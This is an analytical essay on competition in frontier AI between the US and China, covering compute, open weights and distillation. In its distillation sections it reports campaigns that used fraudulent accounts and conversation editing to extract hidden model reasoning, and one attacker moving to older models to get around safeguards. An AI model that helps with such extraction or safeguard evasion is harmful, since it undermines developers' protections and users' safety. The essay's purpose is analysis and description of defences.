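# How openness, talent and supply chains shape competition in frontier AI

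## Who competes, and what it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached at a given date. In late 2026 such models write software, solve graduate-level mathematics problems and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. About a dozen companies build them or follow close behind, nearly all in the United States and China. Politicians increasingly treat the outcome of this competition as a matter of national power. The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) opens with clips in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranks China second and "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum speaks of an arms race that the United States cannot lose.

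But neither country makes everything its companies need. The best American chips are made in a factory in Taiwan that depends on machines from the Netherlands. Programmers in each country also build on the other's models.

### From raw data to a working product

A frontier model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units with adjustable connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. The US government defines weights similarly in NTIA's *Glossary*, as numerical parameters that help determine the output a model gives for an input. Training finds good values for the weights. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without repeating the training.

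Developers start by collecting text, code, images and audio, mostly from the internet, and removing duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples and, in the case of language, predicts the next token (a word or part of one). After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic), according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet good at responding the way users want.

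In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training procedure strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Sometimes the reward comes from human ratings. In mathematics and programming, a checker can test the answer automatically, and developers have used this to train "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

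To deploy a trained model, developers add an interface, filters and tools. Running the model, known as inference, uses compute (computing power) every time somebody asks a question. Reasoning models use more because they run longer on each answer. A laboratory can also deploy a model only to its own staff, so outsiders cannot tell from public releases exactly how far the leader has got.

Pre-training needs vast compute and data, whereas post-training needs moderate compute and a great deal of skilled labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. A developer with few chips can therefore do more to improve an existing model, but will still struggle to serve many customers.

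### Compute, methods, data and people

Compute is the largest expense. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed its finances in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that the company's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of this, and that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence from before December 2025, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure covers only one system, while a laboratory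 that wants to stay at the frontier pays for continuous research.

A frontier developer also has to order computing capacity early. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. A rival that raises the money today will therefore have to wait for the machines. Even so, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s (an Nvidia accelerator used as the standard unit). Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total.

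Methods are the know-how that turns compute into capability, from the design of the network to the engineering that keeps thousands of chips busy. Better methods can partly replace compute. In a "mixture-of-experts" design, for example, only some of the weights are active for each token, which reduces the computation per answer. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so the model needs less memory. American laboratories use such techniques too, but in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) describes efficiency as far more central to Chinese research. Chan attributes this largely to necessity, because Chinese laboratories have less capital and US export controls keep the best chips from them.

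Training data may be running short. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, and projections by the research organisation Epoch AI, cited by Stanford HAI, show the supply of human text running out between 2026 and 2032. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that machine-written text can fully replace it in pre-training. Better data selection helps, however. OLMo 3.1 Think performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, which Stanford HAI credits to pruning and curating the data. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of another, including a rival's, a technique called distillation.

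A frontier laboratory also needs people to choose the experiments and make them work. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, told Brookings that the technical staff of the American laboratories resemble a "relative United Nations". It is becoming harder to say how many people a laboratory needs. Mint, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These are the company's own figures, and lines of code are a poor measure of research, but they suggest that a laboratory's existing model now does part of the work of building the next one.

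### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The developer can monitor how people use the model, change the model, or cut off a user's access.

Anyone may download an open-weight model's weights, run them on their own machines and train them further, and the developer cannot recall them. Developers often keep the training data and code private, in which case outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. A fully open-source model includes the data and code, so anyone with enough compute could repeat the training. Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to having the recipe, which fits fully open-source models better than open-weight ones.

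The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI site, points out that a developer can open or restrict each component separately, and that licences add further conditions. Full openness is rare. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Epoch AI's hand-picked database, Stanford HAI counts 80 whose developers withheld the training code and four with open-source training code.

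Most top American models are closed and many leading Chinese ones are open-weight, largely for commercial reasons. Chan notes that closed models earn far more direct revenue, while free weights attract cost-conscious developers. But a company's nationality is only a rough guide to whether its models are open. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' announcements, lists Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max as closed, and Google, OpenAI and Nvidia all publish some open-weight models alongside their paid ones.

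### The competitors

Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from American organisations in 2025, 30 from Chinese ones and five from South Korean ones. Companies made 87 of all the notable models it counted that year, and universities working alone made one. The table lists the main competitors in late 2026, followed by the countries that matter mainly because they control a stage of the chip supply chain.

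| Competitor | Home | Main models, or place in the chip chain | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Closed, with some separate open-weight models |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Closed |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 | Closed; its Gemma series is open-weight |
| Meta | United States | Successors to the Llama series | Mixed |
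| xAI | United States | Grok | Mostly closed |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V and R series | Open |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Mixed |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Open |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | GLM | Open |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo | Open |
| Mistral | France | Mistral | Mixed |
| Taiwan | | TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip | |
| Netherlands | | ASML alone makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | |
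| Japan, South Korea | | Equipment, chemicals and components | |

The two national groups are months apart. In April 2026, Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as an Anthropic model from February of that year.

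### What firms decide and what states decide

Companies choose what to train, when to release it and in what form, how much of their research to publish, and whom to hire. Governments license exports and issue visas, and they also act as investors, customers and regulators.

Export policy matters a good deal to who can compete. According to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, in November 2026 Nvidia forecast $130 billion in revenue for its next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing to China. Export policy can also restrict models. Earlier that year, Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, after someone bypassed its safeguards. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes an abrupt export-control shutdown that affected every user.

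It is less obvious who leads in funding. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years. China's new state-backed venture fund, which has robotics among its main targets, is worth $138 billion. Edelman thinks a few American companies probably have more free cash than the Chinese state can put into AI, though he invites others to check the sums. Washington's own purchases are small by comparison. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Palantir and Scale AI, which supply the American military, pointed to China when urging a larger budget, and both won contracts.

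"The United States" covers a government and several companies that want different things, and the companies are racing one another. Kyle Chan told Brookings that the American laboratories compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do practically any cognitive task a human can, and that this drives their spending on compute. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in India's *Amar Ujala*, counts twelve models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November 2026. Parekh (2026), in the commentator's newsletter *AI*, gives the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic an identical score. Each of those two laboratories therefore has a close domestic competitor, whatever China does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development for safety's sake unless the whole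 industry does.

These rivals also depend on each other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and offer competing products, and Amazon and Google have also invested in the company, according to Hindustan Times. When Anthropic went public in November, it also sold about $26 billion of shares privately to a group that FORSMILE lists as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. AI companies in the US face state as well as federal rules. New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the state's AI safety law from January 2027.

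In China the state has more say over industry, but its aims differ from those of the laboratories. Beijing's "AI+" policy aims to spread the use of AI across the economy, and Rhodium Group cites a goal of 70% penetration by 2027, a target it considers vague. Yet Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told his staff in July 2026 that the company was still pursuing AGI, and DeepSeek has the same goal. Chan says that calling this a "race" oversimplifies it. Edelman largely agrees, but he sees racing as built into Chinese policy, whereas in the United States it more often serves to justify decisions after the fact.

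### What crosses the borders

Chan also told Brookings that American and Chinese developers depend on each other's models, though neither government intended this. Many American developers like Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, Chan said, and many Chinese developers like Claude.

Methods, weights, people and hardware all pass between the rivals. Developers learn each other's methods from published papers and through distillation. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks these probably included other laboratories training on Claude's answers. Rivals can also get a model's weights when its developer posts them for download. People who move to study or take a job bring what they know with them. Foreign customers get hardware through legal exports or smuggling, or rent it over the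 internet. The following sections cover these four in order, then the leads that remain despite these transfers.

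## How methods pass from one laboratory to another

A training method can be short enough to leave a laboratory in an email. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, testified to the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary that a secret of model training often takes up only a few sentences, perhaps one (Toner, 2026). Rivals don't usually have to steal methods, though, because they can read about many of them, work others out from a finished product, or train a model on the answers of a competitor's model. Economists call it a spillover when rivals make progress from someone else's work without paying for it.

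### Papers, code and clues from products

The transformer, the network design behind almost every frontier language model, comes from a paper that Google researchers posted in 2017. AI researchers usually post a preprint, a paper not yet reviewed by a journal or conference, on a public server as soon as they finish it, so researchers in Beijing can read it on the same day as those in San Francisco. Conferences such as NeurIPS, one of the largest in the field, accept papers months later. By then specialists often know the results, and they attend the conferences largely to question the researchers or recruit them.

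A method can spread through code without a paper. In late 2024 the programmer Keller Jordan posted Muon, an optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training), as code and a blog post. Moonshot AI adapted Muon to large models and reported in February 2025 that it achieved the same result as the standard optimiser with about half the compute. Moonshot published its own version of the code, then used Muon to train Kimi K2 that summer, by which time Jordan had joined OpenAI.

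A product reveals information even when its maker publishes nothing. For instance, rivals can roughly guess a model's size from its price and speed. The most useful clue is often that something works at all, because a rival can then commit researchers and chips to it with less fear that the effort will fail.

Researchers who change employers carry methods with them, and some secrets are stolen. Toner mentions an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took details of how the company builds its technology. She also cites Linwei Ding, who was convicted in January 2026 of taking large amounts of confidential material from Google, much of it about its AI chips.

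### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models are an example of how these channels combine. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later, on 20 January 2025. By DeepSeek's own measurements, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the finished version of o1.

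OpenAI published o1's results but very little of its method. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* explained that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through a long chain of thought, and showed that accuracy kept rising with more training and more time to think. The post included a few complete chains of thought as examples but left out the algorithm, the training problems and the model's size. In the product, OpenAI hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage among its reasons.

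Several of the techniques were already public. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models answer better if they write out intermediate steps. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement-learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question and a checker scores each one. An answer with score r gets the value (r − group mean) / group standard deviation, and training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. Older methods train a second large network to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves memory and compute.

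Outsiders had to guess how OpenAI had put such pieces together. Two popular guesses were that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, or that a separate model graded every step during training. DeepSeek tried both, and its R1 paper lists them as unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek had more success with a simpler method, which it used to train an experimental model called R1-Zero. It gave its base model, V3, problems with checkable answers and rewarded only correctness and the right format. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its solutions grew longer and it began to recheck its own steps, although DeepSeek had given it no worked examples. For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with a few thousand worked examples, which made the model's reasoning easier to read, and then added further rounds of training.

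DeepSeek could infer from o1 that reinforcement learning on long reasoning would work, but it had to work out how to do it itself. Moonshot published a similar method for its Kimi k1.5 model on the same day as R1. Like R1's, it used neither tree search nor step-by-step grading. That two companies found similar methods at about the same time suggests that, after o1, a team with a good base model and enough chips had little left to discover.

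OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. DeepSeek replied in the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published that September, that the web pages it collected contained some text from OpenAI's models but that it had not used such text deliberately. Outsiders can't settle the matter because they can't inspect the training data. But OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek probably did not copy R1's reasoning wholesale from o1, and R1-Zero's training required no reasoning examples.

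The R1 paper then helped other laboratories but did not give complete instructions. Researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied GRPO to a 32-billion-parameter model and at first scored 30% on the AIME, where DeepSeek had reported 47% for a model of that size. They reached 50% after solving several training problems that the paper had not covered, and in March 2025 they published their fixes, code and data as DAPO.

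### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. Toner traces the technique to Google researchers, who introduced it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Companies routinely distil their own models. Google's fast, cheap Gemini Flash models, for example, are distilled from larger Gemini models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by American AI developers, counts distillation as authorised if it happens inside one company or under a permissive licence. Distillation is called "adversarial" when the teacher's owner has not agreed to it.

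With language models, the developer usually sends the teacher many prompts and saves the answers. Let x be a prompt and y the teacher's answer, made up of the tokens y_1, y_2 and so on. At each position t, the student gives every possible next token a probability p, based on the prompt and the tokens so far. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

`−Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)`

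Here `y_<t` means all the tokens before position t. A token from the teacher adds about 0.7 to the sum if the student gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the student gave it a probability of 0.01. The student therefore improves most on tokens it had given a low probability. Pre-training uses the same calculation, with ordinary text instead of the teacher's answers.

The teacher's text contains only part of what the teacher computed. Suppose the teacher gave "rises" a probability of 60% at some position, "increases" 30% and a handful of other words the rest. The saved answer shows just the word that the teacher happened to pick. A student with access to all the probabilities could learn the whole pattern from a single example, by minimising

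`−Σ_t Σ_v q(v | x, y_<t) log p(v | x, y_<t)`

where v runs through every token in the vocabulary and q is the teacher's probability for it. A company can do this with its own models, most simply when teacher and student share a vocabulary. An outsider usually can't, because commercial interfaces return text and at most the probabilities of a few leading tokens.

Distillation works well for skills that a student's base model nearly has already. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek trained one copy of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning, and another copy with large-scale reinforcement learning. The distilled copy scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 47.0% for the other. A much smaller dataset can be enough for a narrow skill. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning from a Google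 model that made it visible at the time. The resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics.

Distillation works less well for transferring broad knowledge. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) describes small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found the imitations about as good as ChatGPT, but tests of factual knowledge and coding showed that they had mostly picked up its style. They improved little on tasks that the imitation data did not cover. The researchers concluded that improving the base model would help more than additional imitation. Distillation also doesn't give a rival the teacher's weights or the tools used to train it. Toner therefore describes it as a way to speed up or skip some phases of development, but says it cannot be used to steal a model wholesale.

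Distillation doesn't transfer the teacher model's safeguards to the student. The teacher may refuse dangerous requests, and its owner may run separate filters around it, but the student learns only from the answers in its training set. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student trained on harmless programming and defensive security work may learn skills that are also useful for attacks.

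Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for a rival to learn from its outputs. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be one number, and a student model can't learn from that number how to solve the problem. A rival that sees only the number has to let its own model find the method by trial and error, which takes compute. Providers therefore show users a summary of the reasoning or none of it.

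OpenAI tested how well hiding a model's reasoning protects against copying. It trained copies of the same student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive security work. Some copies saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the others saw what a normal user sees, which includes summaries. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report on the study, the students that saw the exact reasoning usually did better after the initial training. After a further round of reinforcement learning, they stayed ahead only when OpenAI allowed the most compute for answering, and with less compute the students that saw summaries did better. Hiding reasoning may therefore hinder a rival with enough chips for its own reinforcement learning less than the laboratories' emphasis on it suggests.

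### The accusations and defences of 2026

The American laboratories published detailed accusations of distillation in early 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude's answers to train competing models. Toner classes such activity as a breach of contract. She treats it as an open legal question whether recreating a competitor's training data also amounts to acquiring trade secrets improperly.

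In September Anthropic published a much longer account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which names seven Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Collected Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | Passed some Kimi customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers |
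| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Passed on some users' coding requests and collected Claude's reasoning |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Collected reasoning and had Claude clean it for training |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude to make training data |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges |
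| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Resold access to American models through a shell company, apparently to collect the exchanges |

These counts do not measure how much Claude text went into rival models. Moonshot served some of the answers to its customers, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean text it already had. The report also describes uses that have little to do with imitation. Alibaba used Claude to help with research on model design and to build the tasks for Alibaba's own reinforcement learning, and Zhipu used Claude to grade other models' outputs. A Chinese laboratory that can use a leading American model as a research assistant benefits even if it never trains on the model's answers.

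OpenAI made a similar accusation later that month. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, starting in early July, to make OpenAI's models reproduce their hidden reasoning. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out.

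The US government has backed the companies. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory on 8 September about "aggressive, industrial-scale distillation" by Chinese companies. Beijing called the claims "unfounded accusations" and said the whole industry uses distillation. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

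The accused companies have said less than their government. After Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter, the company did not answer a June request for comment from China's state-run *Global Times*. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who calls distillation a standard way of compressing models and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". This argument defends the technique, which Anthropic also regards as legitimate, but doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

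Beijing appears to take part of the story seriously. NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* (2026), citing The Information, reports that China has opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot over the claim that they secretly sent users' queries to Claude. Anthropic says some of those queries contained police and military surveillance data. Sending such data to an American company would worry the Chinese authorities whether or not anyone trained a model on the answers.

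American developers also train on other companies' models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If Kimi's licence allowed this, the Frontier Model Forum would count it as authorised. Critics also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models on books and web pages without asking the authors.

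The laboratories have responded by making it harder to extract reasoning and misuse accounts. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic stops new accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation, which attackers had done to extract the reasoning. Classifiers look for extraction attempts, and suspicious users may have to prove their identity. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates from early evidence that these measures have reduced harvested data by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, by Anthropic's count, and that Zhipu did not immediately respond to the company's renewed accusations.

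Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic itself expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, and that it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences. Attackers also spread their requests across several providers. Zhipu tried to obtain cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another company's model.

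OpenAI reported comparable results in November. In its own automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra as first released, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and shares technical warning signs with other providers. Toner found in April that such cooperation was weaker than it could be because company lawyers feared antitrust liability. She asked the Justice Department to clarify that AI companies may defend themselves jointly.

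Defending a model against distillation also costs money. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue from distillers, and some honest developers had to update their software because of the defenses. No provider can stop a rival from buying ordinary customers' conversations with its model if an intermediary recorded them.

### How much Chinese progress distillation explains

In February, Anthropic wrote that the rapid advances of the laboratories it had accused depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The company, which supports export controls on chips, used this claim to argue that Chinese progress does not show that the controls are failing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that access to the outputs of American models at each stage of training brings faster and larger gains (CNAS, 2026).

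Other analysts are less sure how much distillation matters. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers can follow so closely, and she warns against policy that assumes Chinese advances rest solely on theft. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before restricting models further. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, takes the attacks seriously but thinks it is unclear how much capability they transfer.

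Anthropic does not say how long the exchanges were. If they averaged 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 0.3 trillion tokens, perhaps a hundredth of a leading model's pre-training data. That would be too little to replace pre-training. But 151 million is nearly 190 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. Even if Alibaba discarded almost all of the exchanges, it would have had plenty for post-training, which has driven much of the recent improvement in models. Anthropic adds that fewer exchanges than these produced significant gains in its own research.

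Measuring directly how much distillation helps Chinese developers would require two versions of the same Chinese model, one trained with the American data and one without it. No developer has published such a comparison, and OpenAI's study does not provide one because all of its student models learned from a teacher model. The new defences may provide some indirect evidence. If extraction has fallen by 90% or more across the main American providers, and distillation matters as much as Anthropic believes, Chinese models released in 2027 should fall further behind. If they keep pace, their developers probably had other sources of progress, although stored transcripts and leaks from other providers will make the result harder to interpret for a while.

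My reading of the evidence so far favours Toner's view.

### What laboratories no longer publish

Distillation is more attractive when the leading developers don't explain their methods, and they explain less than they used to. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters) and the sources of its training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and could hold back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

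The leading American companies still publish test results, safety research and descriptions of how they want their models to behave. They seldom reveal a flagship model's design, data mix or order of training steps. They also seldom share failed experiments, which rivals may spend months repeating. Toner wants companies to disclose more about risks and argues that this would do them little harm, because the information a government needs hardly overlaps with their trade secrets.

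Chinese laboratories have disclosed more. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 gives the number of parameters (671 billion, with 37 billion active for each token), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the chip time (2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800). Two months later, the company released some of the software it uses to run its chips efficiently. American engineers can use all of this, but Chinese engineers learn little from an OpenAI or Anthropic release. As a result, published methods at the frontier now pass mostly from the trailing Chinese laboratories to the leading American ones.

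Politics can also restrict this exchange. In March 2026 NeurIPS added a clause to its rules excluding institutions under US sanctions. A boycott from China followed, and the organisers reversed the decision within days. Various US restriction lists include Huawei, SenseTime and Zhipu, all of which employ active researchers, and a conference without its Chinese authors and reviewers would lose a large part of the field. The clause would have done little to stop methods from spreading, since the same papers appear as preprints. It would mainly have denied the excluded researchers recognition and the chance to talk to their peers.

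### How fast methods improve

The value of borrowed methods depends on how quickly methods improve. Researchers usually measure this by how much less compute it takes each year to train a model to a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that, for models from 2012 to 2023, the compute required halved about every eight months, which is a nearly threefold reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is five to 14 months, so the yearly reduction could be as large as about fivefold or as small as just under twofold.

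Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues put the results of many tests on one scale to compare models that were never given the same test. They found faster progress than earlier studies had, though their results were broadly consistent with those studies. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a far higher rate. He found that for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match an existing capability shrank by an estimated factor of 16 to 60 each year. Scher called this a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

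The rate at which methods improve makes a large difference to a follower. Suppose a company has access to every new method but only a tenth of the compute that the leader used for a certain model. It can match that model after log 10 / log g years, where g is the factor by which methods improve efficiency each year. It waits about 2.1 years if g is 3, ten months if g is 16, and less than seven months if g is 60. Restricting a rival's chips therefore delays it much longer when g is 3 than when g is 60.

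The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 study covers pre-training, whereas Scher includes post-training and looks at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute. Some of those models probably learned from the outputs of stronger ones, so his figure probably reflects distillation as well as better methods. A follower that lost access to the leader's outputs would probably catch up more slowly than his figure suggests.

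How much a developer gains from a borrowed method also depends on how much compute it has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) used small models to test many of the improvements made since 2012. These improvements explained only a small fraction of the progress that earlier work had estimated. Most of the rest came from the move to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. Small models had improved far more slowly than the usual figures imply. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute can therefore get much more out of a borrowed method than a university laboratory with a ten-thousandth.

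## What releasing model weights does to the competition

Publishing a model's weights lets rivals skip the training they would still have to do if they had only read about a new method. Moonshot AI had Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro to itself for less than two weeks each. It began selling access to K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted the weights eleven days later on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October, and anyone could download it from 4 November.

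### From upload to wide use

According to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), the K3 download is 1.56 terabytes. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot stores most of them in four bits each. In its mixture-of-experts design, nearly every layer has 896 small subnetworks, or "experts", and uses 16 of them for each token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists 104 billion active parameters, less than 4% of the total. The rest must still be in memory, because the next token may need different experts. Twenty H100s with 80 gigabytes each could barely hold the weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators.

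Most users therefore rent K3 from a company that hosts it. On the day the weights came out, seven providers offered K3 through OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Hosts of a free model usually undercut each other, so the identical prices may mean that some pay Moonshot a share, or that K3 is expensive to run. A host that runs a good model carelessly can also make it look bad. AI Beat's *Open Weights at One Trillion* reports that Moonshot published tests for the earlier Kimi K2.6 that show whether a provider is running the model correctly.

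Other developers then fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) or compress it to run on cheaper machines. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. This secondary work has become a large part of open-weight development. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records and found that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

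Moonshot's K2 licence only required very large commercial products to display the name "Kimi K2". The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* suggests that Moonshot may have worried about American companies using Chinese models without saying so. The K3 licence goes further by requiring any company that sells access to models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes similar terms for the newer model.

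Moonshot can sue a host that ignores K3's licence, but it can't take back copies of the weights. If somebody finds a dangerous flaw in the model, Moonshot can publish a corrected version, but people may keep using the old one.

### What a rival gets, and what it still lacks

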